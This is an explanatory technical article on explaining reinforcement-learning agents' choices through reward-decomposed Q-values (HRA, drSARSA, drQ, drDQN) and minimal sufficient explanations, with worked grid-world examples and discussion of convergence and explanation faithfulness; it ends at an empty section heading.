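# Explaining a reinforcement-learning agent's actions by reward decomposition and Shapley values over Q-values

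## Why a Q-value does not explain an action

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Many agents choose actions using Q-values. A Q-value estimates how much reward will follow if the agent takes a particular action now. The agent computes one Q-value for each action and takes the action with the highest. The Q-values therefore show which action the agent will take, but not why that action has the highest value.

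Explainable reinforcement learning tries to explain why agents act as they do. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reviewed more than 250 papers and sorted them by what they explain: the agent's whole policy, a stretch of its behaviour, or one action in one situation. Reward decomposition and Shapley values, the two methods that split a Q-value into parts, are mostly used to explain single actions.

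### States, rewards and returns

At each step, the agent observes a state, which is made up of values called state features. One example is the velocity of a self-driving car (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025, *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*). The agent then takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a number that may be negative. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions.

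Rewards often arrive long after the action that earned them, so the agent has to care about more than the next one. What it tries to maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards from some moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it is fifteen steps away and 0.84 if it is seventeen steps away, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). This gives the agent a mild incentive to reach rewards sooner. The designer sets the strength of that incentive by choosing γ, just as he or she chooses the rewards.

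The state value V(s) is the return the agent can expect, on average, if it starts in state s and follows its policy. The Q-value Q(s,a) is the return it can expect, on average, if it first takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. Action a need not be one the policy would ever pick, so Q-values can be used to compare all the actions available in a state. A greedy policy takes the action with the highest Q-value.

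A toy world from the same textbook makes this concrete. Five cells stand in a column. The agent can occupy the middle three, s₁, s₂ and s₃ from top to bottom, and can move up or down. The cells at both ends finish the episode. Entering the bottom one pays a reward of 1, and nothing else pays anything. With γ = 0.9 and the best possible policy, the Q-values are:

| State | Q(s, up) | Q(s, down) |
|---|---|---|
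| s₁ | 0 | 0.81 |
| s₂ | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| s₃ | 0.81 | 1.00 |

In s₂ the greedy agent compares Q-values of 0.90 for down and 0.73 for up, and moves down. Both values come from the same reward of 1, discounted for one step of delay if the agent goes down and three steps (0.9³) if it goes up first and has to come back. With γ = 1, delay would not reduce the reward's value, so both actions would be worth 1 and would tie under the greedy rule.

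This example has one source of reward and one feature, the agent's position, so the reader can work out by hand where the 0.90 comes from, without an explanation method. This becomes difficult when there are several sources of reward and dozens of features.

### How the agent gets its Q-values

An agent seldom knows the rules of its world, so it has to estimate Q-values from experience. Q-learning, which Watkins and Dayan described in 1992, keeps a table with one entry per state and action. All entries can start at zero. After each step, in which the agent took action a in state s, received reward r and landed in state s′, it corrects one entry:

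Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

The first two terms in the bracket, the reward just received and the discounted value of the best action available next, add up to a new estimate of the action's value. The whole bracket is the difference between this estimate and the old entry, and the step size α sets what fraction of that difference to add to the old entry.

In the column world, with α = 1, the agent learns nothing until it first reaches the bottom cell, when Q(s₃, down) becomes 1. In the next episode it steps from s₂ to s₃, and Q(s₂, down) becomes 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. An episode later, Q(s₁, down) becomes 0.81. Value spreads backwards from the reward one step at a time, and each entry is computed from other entries that are also estimates.

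An agent that always took the action with the highest current estimate might never find out that another action was better. The usual remedy is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent acts at random with probability ε and greedily otherwise. This creates two policies, the exploring one that gathers the experience and the greedy one that the designer will eventually want to run. Q-learning estimates the values of the greedy policy even while the agent explores, because its update uses the highest Q-value in the next state, maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′), whatever the agent does there. Learning about one policy from the behaviour of another is called off-policy learning. SARSA, a slightly later algorithm, replaces that maximum with the Q-value of the action the agent actually takes in s′, even if that action is random. It therefore learns on-policy, which means it estimates the values of the exploring policy.

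The difference appears even in the column world. Suppose the agent explores with ε = 0.2, so that it moves down nine times in ten. The on-policy values of the two actions in s₂ are then about 0.88 and 0.62, rather than 0.90 and 0.73. Going up is undervalued because an exploring agent in s₁ may move into the top cell and finish with nothing. The agent still prefers to go down, but the gap between the values is 0.26 instead of 0.17, so an explanation based on the gap would overstate the preference by about half.

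Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues raised this objection to explaining agents with SARSA's values in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019). Designers normally switch exploration off after training, so the values describe the exploring policy, which no longer runs. They argue that exploring less during training does not solve the problem, because an explanation also needs accurate values for the actions the agent rejects, and only exploration provides those. A similar mismatch can arise after training if people cannot let the finished agent run freely and may have to explain it from records of agents that acted differently. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses this problem.

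A table of Q-values becomes impractical when there are many possible states. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained an agent to play from the screen, using a stack of four 84-by-84 grey-scale images, or 28,224 numbers, as input. A table would need a row for every possible combination of pixels, and what the agent learned in one row would not carry over to the others. They replaced the table with a neural network, the deep Q-network (DQN). It takes the state as input and outputs one Q-value per action, so the agent can compare all its actions after a single pass through the network. Training adjusts the network's weights to shrink the squared gap between Q(s,a) and the target r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′). The agent trains on random samples from a memory of its recent steps. Those samples come from earlier versions of the policy, so the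 method has to be off-policy. On seven Atari games, the network beat all earlier methods on six and a human expert on three.

Q-learning with a table provably converges to the right values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. That proof does not carry over to neural networks, whose training can diverge, so a DQN's Q-values are estimates and may be poor ones. Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 during training, to keep the games on one scale. A Q-value from their network is therefore closer to a discounted tally of good events minus bad ones, and is not the forecast of the score that a spectator might assume.

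### What the number leaves out

Juozapaitis and colleagues illustrate the problem with a racing game in which the agent's car swerves. A user can see that Q(swerve) is greater than Q(straight), but can't tell from this whether the swerve brought the car nearer the goal or avoided a crash.

Two cars can have the same Q-values for different reasons. Suppose Q(swerve) = 7.2 and Q(straight) = 5.0, and reward comes from two sources, progress towards the goal and a penalty for crashing. One car might expect 9.0 from progress and −4.0 from crashes if it drives straight, and 7.5 and −0.3 if it swerves, so swerving gives up some progress for safety. Another might expect 5.5 and −0.5 if it drives straight, and 8.0 and −0.8 if it swerves, so swerving accepts slightly more danger for much more progress. An engineer worried about crashes would want to treat these cars very differently, even though they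 have the same Q-values and both swerve.

The designer wrote the reward for progress and the penalty for crashing separately, but the training set-up added them together before the agent received them. Real reward functions can combine far more terms. Juozapaitis and colleagues cite one for the video game Dota 2 that sums more than ten kinds of reward, including kills, deaths, assists and net worth.

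In reward decomposition, the agent learns a separate Q-value for each type of reward, and these component Q-values add up to the ordinary one. They show what the agent stands to gain or lose of each type of reward by taking an action. For the first car, they would show that swerving reduces progress reward by 1.5 and crash penalties by 3.7.

The other method leaves the reward whole and divides the Q-value among the state features, which are the parts of what the agent observes. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it. Each feature's share is the amount it raises or lowers the Q-value. For example, the distance to the barrier ahead might lower Q(straight) a great deal, and the car's speed might lower it a little.

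*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) puts the two methods in different families. It classes feature attributions as identifying the immediate context that mattered for an action, and reward decomposition as describing the action in terms of the agent's objectives. Neither method can replace the other. If the engineer learns that the barrier's distance mattered, they still don't know whether it mattered because barriers cause crashes or because they slow the car down. Nor does knowing that the crash penalty decided the action show which sensor reading, possibly a faulty one, made a crash look likely.

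### Why this action, and why not that one

"Why did the car swerve?" can mean "Why is Q(swerve) as high as 7.2?", which is about a single Q-value. It can also mean "Why did the car swerve rather than drive straight on?", and answering that requires explaining the difference between the two actions' Q-values, 7.2 − 5.0 = 2.2.

The two questions can have different answers. Suppose the finish line is close, and this adds 4 to the Q-value of every action. It then accounts for more than half of the 7.2 but none of the 2.2 difference between the actions. A list of what contributed most to Q(swerve) would put the finish line at the top, although the car would have swerved without it. Adding the same amount to every Q-value doesn't change what a greedy agent does, because its choice depends only on the differences between them. To explain a choice, it is usually better to ask why the agent preferred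 one action to another.

To ask why an agent chose one action over another, the user also has to name the alternative. The games that Mnih and colleagues used offered between 4 and 18 actions, so each chosen action can be compared with up to 17 others, and the reason for not braking may be unrelated to the reason for not turning left. Juozapaitis and colleagues build their explanations around such pairs of actions. Other researchers have compared actions without using Q-values. Milani and colleagues describe work by Cruz and co-workers in which the explanation gives each action's chance of completing the task, in their example 85 per cent for the chosen action and 38 per cent for the alternative. These probabilities are easy to understand but, like Q-values, they show how much better an action is without showing in what respect.

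### Faithful and merely convincing

Avoiding a crash was not the deciding factor when the second of the two imaginary cars swerved. A spectator who saw it swerve past a barrier in the road would still readily accept that explanation, because it fits the scene and sounds like what a human driver would say.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that researchers often conflate. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing. It is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. The same distinction applies to reinforcement learning. They imagine a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome here, because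 the judge will act on it.

Asking people whether an explanation seems right cannot show that it is faithful, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Testing whether people perform better with explanations than without cannot show this either. Jacovi and Goldberg give the fictional example of a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights, catch more of the model's errors and do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model made its decisions.

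Some systems learn to explain an agent's actions in fluent prose from pairs of actions and human-written reasons for them. Milani and colleagues warn that these rationalisations can raise people's trust without being based on the agent's decision process.

Methods that explain Q-values have an advantage with a greedy agent. It always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so a correct account of the Q-values is a correct account of the choice. The account can still be wrong, because component Q-values are learned estimates and an attribution to features depends on what one assumes the agent would do without them. Reward decomposition needs testing too, even though it looks especially trustworthy because the designer builds it into the agent before training. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has tested it. They point to attention mechanisms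 in language models, which many researchers took to be self-explanatory until later work cast doubt on them.

Researchers have not agreed on how to run such a test. Nobody can observe a network's reasoning directly, so they rely on indirect measures. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, notes that these measures rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will prove faithful on every input, because an explanation simplifies and so must lose something. They would rather measure how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs. For a driving agent, that might mean trusting the explanations on an open road but not in heavy traffic.

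## Splitting a Q-value by type of reward

To learn component Q-values, the agent must receive a separate number at each step for each type of reward (called a reward component). It still tries to maximise the total, R(s,a) = Σ_c R_c(s,a), where c runs over the components.

### Why the parts add up

The component Q-value Q_c(s,a) is the return the agent can expect from component c alone if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. To see how these values relate to the ordinary Q-value, write E for the average over all the futures that can follow action a under that policy. Then:

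Q(s,a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ,aₜ) ]

= E[ Σₜ γᵗ Σ_c R_c(sₜ,aₜ) ]

= Σ_c E[ Σₜ γᵗ R_c(sₜ,aₜ) ]

= Σ_c Q_c(s,a)

The third line follows from the linearity of expectation, which means that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, even if the parts depend on one another. For example, a car that drives faster may make more progress and also crash more often, but its average total reward is still the sum of its average rewards for progress and crashes. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, note that each component may be a non-linear function of the state, as long as the total is a plain or weighted sum of the components.

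The result holds for any policy, good or bad, but every component has to use the same policy and the same discount factor. The column world shows why the policy matters. The agent moves among s₁, s₂ and s₃, and the episode ends when it enters the cell above s₁ or the cell below s₃. Suppose that each move now costs 0.1 in fuel, on top of the reward of 1 for entering the cell below s₃. With γ = 0.9, the best policy is still to go down from every cell, and the values in the middle cell s₂ are:

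| Action in s₂ | Goal | Fuel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| down | 0.90 | −0.19 | 0.71 |
| up | 0.73 | −0.34 | 0.39 |

If the agent goes down, it reaches the reward in two moves, through s₃. The fuel value of going up is −0.34 because the agent then has to come back, taking four moves in total. An agent that minimized only fuel use would leave through the top cell after two moves, for a fuel value of −0.19. Adding that to the goal value of 0.73 gives 0.54, which is more than any agent can earn by going up, because it would have to both leave at the top and return to the bottom.

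If the designer gives the components weights, the component Q-values don't include them, so anyone can change the weights later and recompute the total. For the first of the two imaginary cars, halving the crash penalty would raise Q(straight) from 5.0 to 7.0. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that the new total still describes the old policy, not how the car would drive if retrained with the smaller penalty.

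Linearity also allows other splits. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits the expected outcome by time step. An engineer could combine the two splits to show the expected reward of each type at each time step.

### From faster learning to explanation

Researchers first split rewards to build agents from simpler pieces and to speed up learning. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) built a complex agent out of subagents, each with its own reward function and learning process. Each subagent passes a Q-value for every action to a central arbitrator, which takes the action with the highest sum. Russell and Zimdars preferred passing Q-values to having the subagents recommend actions, because a recommendation identifies a subagent's best action but doesn't show how much expected reward that subagent would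 lose if the arbitrator chose another.

They also found that the overall policy is globally optimal if every subagent uses SARSA, but suboptimal if every subagent uses Q-learning on its own reward.

van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, knowingly gave up that optimality in exchange for speed. Their method, HRA, gives each component its own set of outputs on a shared network. A component that rewards the agent for eating one particular fruit depends only on where the agent is and whether that fruit is still there, so its values are much easier to learn than those of the whole game. In one test, an agent had to collect five fruits placed at random among ten possible locations on a 10-by-10 grid. With one component per location, HRA clearly beat a DQN that used the same network. HRA also scored above human level on the Atari game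 Ms. Pac-Man.

van Seijen and colleagues tried two versions of HRA. In one, each component learns the value of its own best behaviour. In the other, each component learns the value of acting at random. Components of the random version do add up to a genuine Q-value, because they all share one policy, but it is the Q-value of an agent that moves at random. That version did better on the fruit task. Juozapaitis and colleagues, and most of the later discussion, use the name HRA for the version in which each component follows its own best behaviour, and so does the rest of this account.

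In 2018, Erwig, Fern and colleagues used reward decomposition for a new purpose, to explain a program's decisions. Their paper, *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, covers programs in which the programmer leaves some decisions open and reinforcement learning fills them in. The programmer labels the different types of reward, and a separate Q-function is trained for each label. In their example, an agent collects fruit on a grid where lightning can kill it, with one Q-function for the fruit and another for the lightning.

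A year later, three of them joined Juozapaitis and Doshi-Velez to examine the learning rules with explanation in mind. When the aim is fast learning, wrong component values do no harm if the agent still behaves well. But explanations need correct values, because people read the values themselves, for instance to compare two actions.

### Three rules that differ in the next action

Juozapaitis and colleagues compared three learning rules that share one update. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives r_c from component c and lands in s′, it corrects that component's value:

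Q_c(s,a) ← Q_c(s,a) + α [ r_c + γ Q_c(s′,a′) − Q_c(s,a) ]

The rules differ only in a′, the next action whose value enters the update.

| Rule | Next action a′ | Whose returns the values describe |
|---|---|---|
| HRA | The best action for component c alone | A different imaginary agent for each component |
| drSARSA | The action the agent actually takes in s′ | The agent while it explores |
| drQ | The action with the highest sum over all components | The greedy agent |

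drSARSA is a decomposed version of SARSA and follows Russell and Zimdars. The name drQ stands for decomposed reward Q-learning. Juozapaitis and colleagues adapted it from an algorithm that Kok and Vlassis had published in 2004 for teams of cooperating agents.

A small example shows how much the next action matters. An agent stands outside a room. If it stays outside, it receives a guaranteed wage of 15 and the episode ends. If it enters, it can take either 10 in gold or 9 in treasure, but not both, and then the episode ends. The discount factor is 1, and the reward components are wage, gold and treasure.

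HRA finds the best action for each component separately. Entering therefore has a gold value of 10, from taking the gold, and a treasure value of 9, from taking the treasure. These sum to 19, more than the wage of 15, so the agent enters. Inside, it compares 10 with 9, takes the gold, and ends up 5 worse off than if it had stayed outside. An explanation based on its values would list 9 in treasure among the reasons for entering, although the agent never takes any treasure.

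drQ first finds the best action for the sum, which is to take the gold, and uses it for every component. Entering is then worth 10 in gold and nothing in treasure. The total of 10 is less than 15, so the agent stays outside.

The result for drSARSA depends on how much the agent explores. With ε = 0.2, the agent takes the gold nine times in ten, so entering is worth 9 in gold and 0.9 in treasure.

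| Rule | Gold value of entering | Treasure value of entering | Total | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRA | 10 | 9 | 19 | enter |
| drSARSA, ε = 0.2 | 9 | 0.9 | 9.9 | stay outside |
| drQ | 10 | 0 | 10 | stay outside |

drSARSA makes the right choice here, but its 0.9 in treasure comes entirely from random moves that stop once the designer switches exploration off.

HRA's mistake is to add up the maxima when it should take the maximum of the sum:

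Σ_c maxₐ′ Q_c(s′,a′) ≥ maxₐ′ Σ_c Q_c(s′,a′)

The two sides are equal only if a single action is best for every component. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) showed in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* that HRA therefore overestimates the value of states where the components favour different actions. This can stop an agent from ever collecting a reward. Suppose it can take a reward of 1 from one component, take a reward of 1 from another, or wait, and that taking either reward ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, waiting is worth 0.9 to each component, because each value is calculated as if the agent will collect that component's reward next. The values for waiting sum to 1.8, while taking either reward is worth only 1, so the agent waits. It faces the same values at every later step, so it waits forever.

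Laroche and colleagues saw this happen in Pac-Boy, a simplified version of Ms. Pac-Man, with a separate learner for every possible fruit. With γ = 0.9, the agent went to the middle of the maze and stood still until a ghost came close. With γ = 0.4, it played almost perfectly. The waiting example suggests that the lower γ helped because waiting is then worth only 0.8, which is less than taking a reward. Heavy discounting can therefore hide HRA's error, but the agent then largely ignores distant rewards.

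### Whether drQ's components converge

With drQ, the total is easy to deal with. Call the best action for the sum a⁺. Every component uses a⁺ as its next action, so adding up their targets gives:

Σ_c [ r_c + γ Q_c(s′,a⁺) ] = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′)

This is the ordinary Q-learning target. Laroche and colleagues proved that if every component's learner receives the full state, the separate updates add up exactly to the Q-learning update on the whole reward, so the usual convergence proof applies to the total.

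An explanation needs correct components as well as a correct total, because a total of 10 could consist of 10 and 0 or of 4 and 6. Juozapaitis and colleagues gave the first proof that the components converge too. Their theorem requires the same conditions as ordinary Q-learning with a table, including step sizes that satisfy Σₜ αₜ = ∞ and Σₜ αₜ² < ∞. Under these conditions, every Q_c(s,a) converges with probability 1 to the return from component c under the optimal policy.

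The usual proof does not establish this directly. It shows that the Q-learning update, applied to the whole table of values, is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two tables closer together by a fixed factor. Repeating the update therefore pulls every table towards the same final values. The update to a single component in drQ is not a contraction early in learning, because its target depends on a⁺, and a tiny change in another component can switch a⁺ to a different action.

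In the room example, suppose two tables agree on everything, including a value of 10 for the gold, except that the treasure's value is 9.99 in the first and 10.01 in the second. Then a⁺ is to take the gold in the first table and the treasure in the second. With γ = 0.9, the update target for the gold value of entering is 9 in the first table and 0 in the second, so a difference of 0.02 has become a difference of 9. The total hardly changes, from 9.000 to 9.009.

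Juozapaitis and colleagues showed that the component updates become a contraction after a finite number of steps. The total Q-value converges by the usual argument, and once it is accurate enough, the action that maximizes it stops changing. Each component's update then evaluates a fixed policy, which is a contraction that converges to the correct component values.

Exact ties are a problem for this argument. If the treasure were also worth 10, taking either the gold or the treasure would be optimal. Entering would be worth 10 in gold and 0 in treasure under one optimal policy, and the reverse under the other. The total would still converge to 10, but small errors could keep changing which action looks best, and the components would have no single correct values to converge to. The theorem refers to "the" optimal policy, so it is safest to read it as applying where there is only one, or the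 agent always breaks ties the same way.

In *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022) prove that the total converges for a broad family of algorithms that includes Russell and Zimdars's, but they take a different view of what the components mean. They say that the value of a single component has no meaning of its own, such as the expected return from that type of reward, because each component is computed using the next action chosen from the total. It therefore doesn't by itself solve a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of an action in terms of the reward it brings and the value of the state that follows.

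This is a fair warning about component values that someone reads off partway through training, while the policy is still changing. For plain drQ, it does not hold once the policy has settled on the optimal one, π*. Each component then satisfies

Q_c(s,a) = E[ r_c + γ Q_c(s′,π*(s′)) ],

which is the Bellman equation for the return from component c under π*. The value therefore has exactly the meaning that an explanation needs.

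### The deep version

For problems too large for a table, Juozapaitis and colleagues combined drQ with a DQN and called the result drDQN. Each component has its own outputs, with weights θ_c, though the components may share the early layers of a network. As in a DQN, the agent trains on random batches from its memory, here of k steps each, but the memory now holds the separate rewards. The loss for component c is:

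L(θ_c) = Σᵢ ( y_c,ᵢ − Q_c(sᵢ,aᵢ;θ_c) )²

y_c,ᵢ = r_c,ᵢ + γ Q_c(s′ᵢ,a⁺ᵢ;θ′_c)

a⁺ᵢ = the action a′ with the highest Σ_c Q_c(s′ᵢ,a′;θ′_c)

If the episode ended at that step, the target y_c,ᵢ is just the reward r_c,ᵢ. The weights θ′_c are an older copy of θ_c. The algorithm updates this copy only from time to time, so the targets don't shift with every training step.

The deep versions of the other rules change only a⁺ᵢ. HRA uses each component's own best action, and drSARSA uses an action drawn from the exploring policy in the stored next state. The convergence theorem covers only the tabular case, so the accuracy of drDQN's components has to be tested by experiment.

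### Checking the components in Cliffworld

Juozapaitis and colleagues ran such an experiment in Cliffworld, a grid small enough to compute the right answers exactly. It contains cliffs, a monster, gold and two treasures. The reward is −10 for entering a cliff cell, +10 for gold, +1 for the upper treasure and +15 for the lower treasure. There is also a penalty for reaching the monster. An episode ends when the agent reaches a cliff, the monster or a treasure. The best policy goes around the cliffs to the lower treasure and avoids the monster.

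They trained drDQN, deep drSARSA and HRA with four reward components (cliff, gold, monster and treasure), a discount factor of 0.99, and an exploration rate that fell from 0.9 to 0.1. At several points during training, they used the known rules of the grid to calculate the true component Q-values of the agent's current greedy policy, and measured the average absolute difference between these and the learned values. The learning curves are averages over five runs.

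drDQN and drSARSA both learned the optimal policy, and their component values ended up almost exactly right. HRA failed to learn the optimal policy, and its component values stayed far from those of the policy it was following.

The HRA agent's strangest mistake occurred in cell (3,4), directly below the treasure. It should have moved up, but it moved right, bumped into the wall, and kept doing so until the episode ran out. It did this because every move except up had a gold value as well as a treasure value, although the agent never went on to collect the gold. Moving up had no gold value because it would end the episode. The gold value for bumping into the wall assumed that the agent would then fetch gold from among the cliffs, while the treasure value assumed that it would then take the treasure. Each was possible, but the agent could not do both as the values assumed. Waiting one step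 reduces the value of the 15-point treasure by only 0.15, so even the value of distant gold that it never collected was enough to keep the agent at the wall, as in the waiting example.

This is good evidence against using HRA for explanations, and it confirms the theory behind drQ in practice. It is weaker evidence about deep learning, because each component used a linear network whose input was a list of grid cells, with a 1 for the agent's cell and a 0 for every other. Such a network has one adjustable number per cell and action, so it is effectively a table.

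In Cliffworld, the deep version of drSARSA came close to the greedy policy's true values even though the agent still explored at a rate of 0.1. The results therefore also give little support to the objection that drSARSA's values mislead because they describe an exploring agent. The distortion from exploration depends on the task and on how much random moves reduce the reward.

### A claim about separate training

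In *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used the method on two simulated robots. One, an arm, had to pick up coloured cubes and leave bowls alone, and its reward had one component for shape and one for colour. The other, a flying agent, had to find flat, coloured landing spots. They trained a separate network for each component. Citing Russell and Zimdars, they state that Q-functions trained separately on each component can produce the same behaviour as one trained on the summed reward.

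Lu and colleagues train a separate network for each component, but they update every network using the next action that is best for the sum, so the training of each one depends on the others at every step. They say that the equivalence depends on this choice of action. The claim would be false in general if "individually" meant that each component learned from its own best next action, which is HRA's rule. Russell and Zimdars reported that this rule leads to suboptimal behaviour.

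With a table, the claim then holds exactly under several conditions. The component rewards must add up to the whole reward and share a discount factor. All the components must learn from the same experiences with the same step size, start from values that add up to those of the undecomposed agent, and receive the full state. Laroche and colleagues found that the guarantee disappears when each learner receives only part of the state, because its input then doesn't determine which action is best for the sum. But they never saw learning fail to converge in their experiments. The robots meet the condition on the state, since both networks receive the same image.

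Even so, the match is not exact with deep networks. When two networks each reduce their own error, the sum of their outputs does not generally change as the output of one network trained on the total reward would. At most, the two approaches should behave similarly once both have learned accurate values.

The robot results fit that weaker claim. In the grasping task, the decomposed agent made the best possible choice 90.93 per cent of the time over ten runs, compared with 87.64 per cent for an agent trained by ordinary Q-learning on the summed reward. Lu and colleagues report spreads of 0.066 and 0.059. If these are fractions, meaning 6.6 and 5.9 percentage points, the difference between the agents is small compared with the variation between runs. Splitting the reward did not visibly hurt performance, but there is no strong reason to think it helped.

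Lu and colleagues infer from these success rates that the explanations are reliable "to a certain extent". The test doesn't support that conclusion, because errors in the components can cancel out. If the colour value of every action were 0.2 too high and the shape value 0.2 too low, the robot would make the same choices, but the explanation would overstate colour each time. The task is also a weak test of the learning rule, because the rules differ only in how they handle what happens after each action, and later rewards probably contribute little here. In a worked example, the chosen cube has a total Q-value of 1.07, while a single ideal grasp can earn a reward of up to 2. Cliffworld is a simpler task but a better test, because each component is compared with its true value.

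### What the split costs

A DQN needs one output per action, while a decomposed network needs one for each combination of component and action, or |C| × |A| in total. That is 16 outputs instead of 4 in Cliffworld, and 40 instead of 4 in the fruit task of van Seijen and colleagues. If the components share their early layers, the extra outputs add little computation. Lu and colleagues instead used a whole network per component, and in the grasping task each network gives a Q-value for every pixel of a 320-by-160 image. Two components therefore need two networks and 102,400 outputs.

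Learning can also become harder, because the agent has to get several predictions right instead of one. MacGlashan and colleagues compared decomposed and ordinary agents on eight simulated control tasks and found that a straightforward decomposition did significantly worse overall. The decomposed agent matched the ordinary one only after they adjusted the training method, in a version called SAC-D. In the fruit task, decomposition helped because the separate values were simpler than the total. Whether a split helps or hurts learning therefore depends partly on whether each component is easier to predict than the whole.

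After training, explaining a choice takes almost no extra computation, because the agent already computes all the component values when it chooses an action. The main practical restriction is that the training environment must report each type of reward separately. If an agent learned only from the total reward, an engineer could still estimate component values by running its policy in an environment that reports the types separately, and trying the rejected actions as well. These estimates would describe the returns the agent can expect, but the agent would not have used them to choose its actions.

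## Comparing two actions reward by reward

To explain a choice with component Q-values, a user has to compare those of the chosen action with those of an action the agent rejected. Erwig and colleagues did this by subtraction. Their reward difference explanation (RDX) for preferring action a to action b in state s has one number for each component c:

Δ_c(s,a,b) = Q_c(s,a) − Q_c(s,b)

A positive difference is an advantage of a over b, and a negative difference is a disadvantage. The component Q-values add up to the whole Q-value, so the differences add up to Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) and account for the entire preference.

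In *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent trained on the Atari game Gopher has two reward components, labelled Gopher and Ground. In one state, moving left is worth 0.882 in Gopher reward and 0.683 in Ground reward, while moving left and firing is worth 0.486 and 0.730. The RDX is therefore +0.396 for Gopher and −0.047 for Ground. The agent moves left without firing because the gain in Gopher reward outweighs the small loss in Ground reward.

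### The shortest list that settles the choice

An RDX with two numbers is easy to read, but one with ten or more can overwhelm people. Erwig and colleagues therefore proposed the minimal sufficient explanation (MSX), the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Juozapaitis and colleagues extended the MSX to also list the most important disadvantages.

The first half starts from the total disadvantage d, the sum of everything that counts against action a:

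d = Σ |Δ_c| over all components with Δ_c < 0

MSX⁺ = the smallest set M of components with Σ_{c∈M} Δ_c > d

A greedy procedure finds this set by adding up the advantages from largest to smallest until the total exceeds d. No other set of the same size can have a higher total, so if the three largest advantages do not exceed d, no other three will.

The second half explains why a shorter list would not do. It uses the just-insufficient advantage v, which is the total of MSX⁺ without its smallest member:

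v = Σ_{c∈MSX⁺} Δ_c − min_{c∈MSX⁺} Δ_c

MSX⁻ = the smallest set M of components with Σ_{c∈M} (−Δ_c) > v

The disadvantages in MSX⁻ would outweigh the remaining advantages in MSX⁺ if any one advantage were removed. The same greedy procedure finds these disadvantages, starting with the largest.

Suppose a car with five reward components swerves, and its RDX for swerving rather than driving straight on is:

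| Component | Difference |
|---|---|
| Crashes | +5 |
| Traffic fines | +3 |
| Tyre wear | +1 |
| Progress | −6 |
| Fuel | −1 |

The total disadvantage d is 6 + 1 = 7. The largest advantage, 5, does not exceed 7, but 5 + 3 = 8 does, so MSX⁺ is {+5, +3}. Removing the smaller of the two leaves v = 5. The loss of progress, 6, exceeds v by itself, so MSX⁻ is {−6}. The car swerved because the lower risk of crashes and fines outweighed everything against swerving, and both advantages were needed because swerving gave up so much progress. The explanation leaves out tyre wear and fuel.

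An MSX shows which action the agent prefers, but not by how much. If the differences were +10, +10, +10 and −1, the MSX would contain only one advantage of 10 and the disadvantage of 1, although the Q-values differ by 29.

Erwig and colleagues measured how short these explanations are in their fruit-collecting task, which had nine reward components, one for each of eight fruit locations and one for lightning. In one state, the agent preferred moving right over moving up because advantages totaling 0.22 from three fruits outweighed four disadvantages totaling 0.20. It preferred moving right over moving left because of a single fruit. Under an optimal policy, one component was enough to explain the preference for the vast majority of action pairs. The task used one small grid, and explanations will be longer where many components matter about equally.

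Shorter explanations are not always better for readers. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) describes a user study in which people often preferred complete explanations of a policy to contrastive ones, and never did worse with them, at least when the complete explanations were reasonably sized. If an agent has only four or five reward components, it may be best to show the whole RDX.

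The definition of the MSX also has a small gap when every difference is positive. In that case d is 0 and MSX⁺ has to add up to more than 0, so the formula, read literally, returns the largest advantage instead of the empty set. The second half then has no solution, since v is 0 and there are no disadvantages to exceed it. Juozapaitis and colleagues nevertheless write that both halves are empty in this case, because a is better than b in every respect.

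It also has no solution when v equals d. With differences of +5, +3 and −5, MSX⁺ contains both advantages, so v is 5, and the only disadvantage, also 5, does not exceed it. Exact ties are unlikely with learned values. A program can handle both cases by returning nothing when there are no disadvantages and listing all of them when their sum equals v.

### An earlier and stricter version

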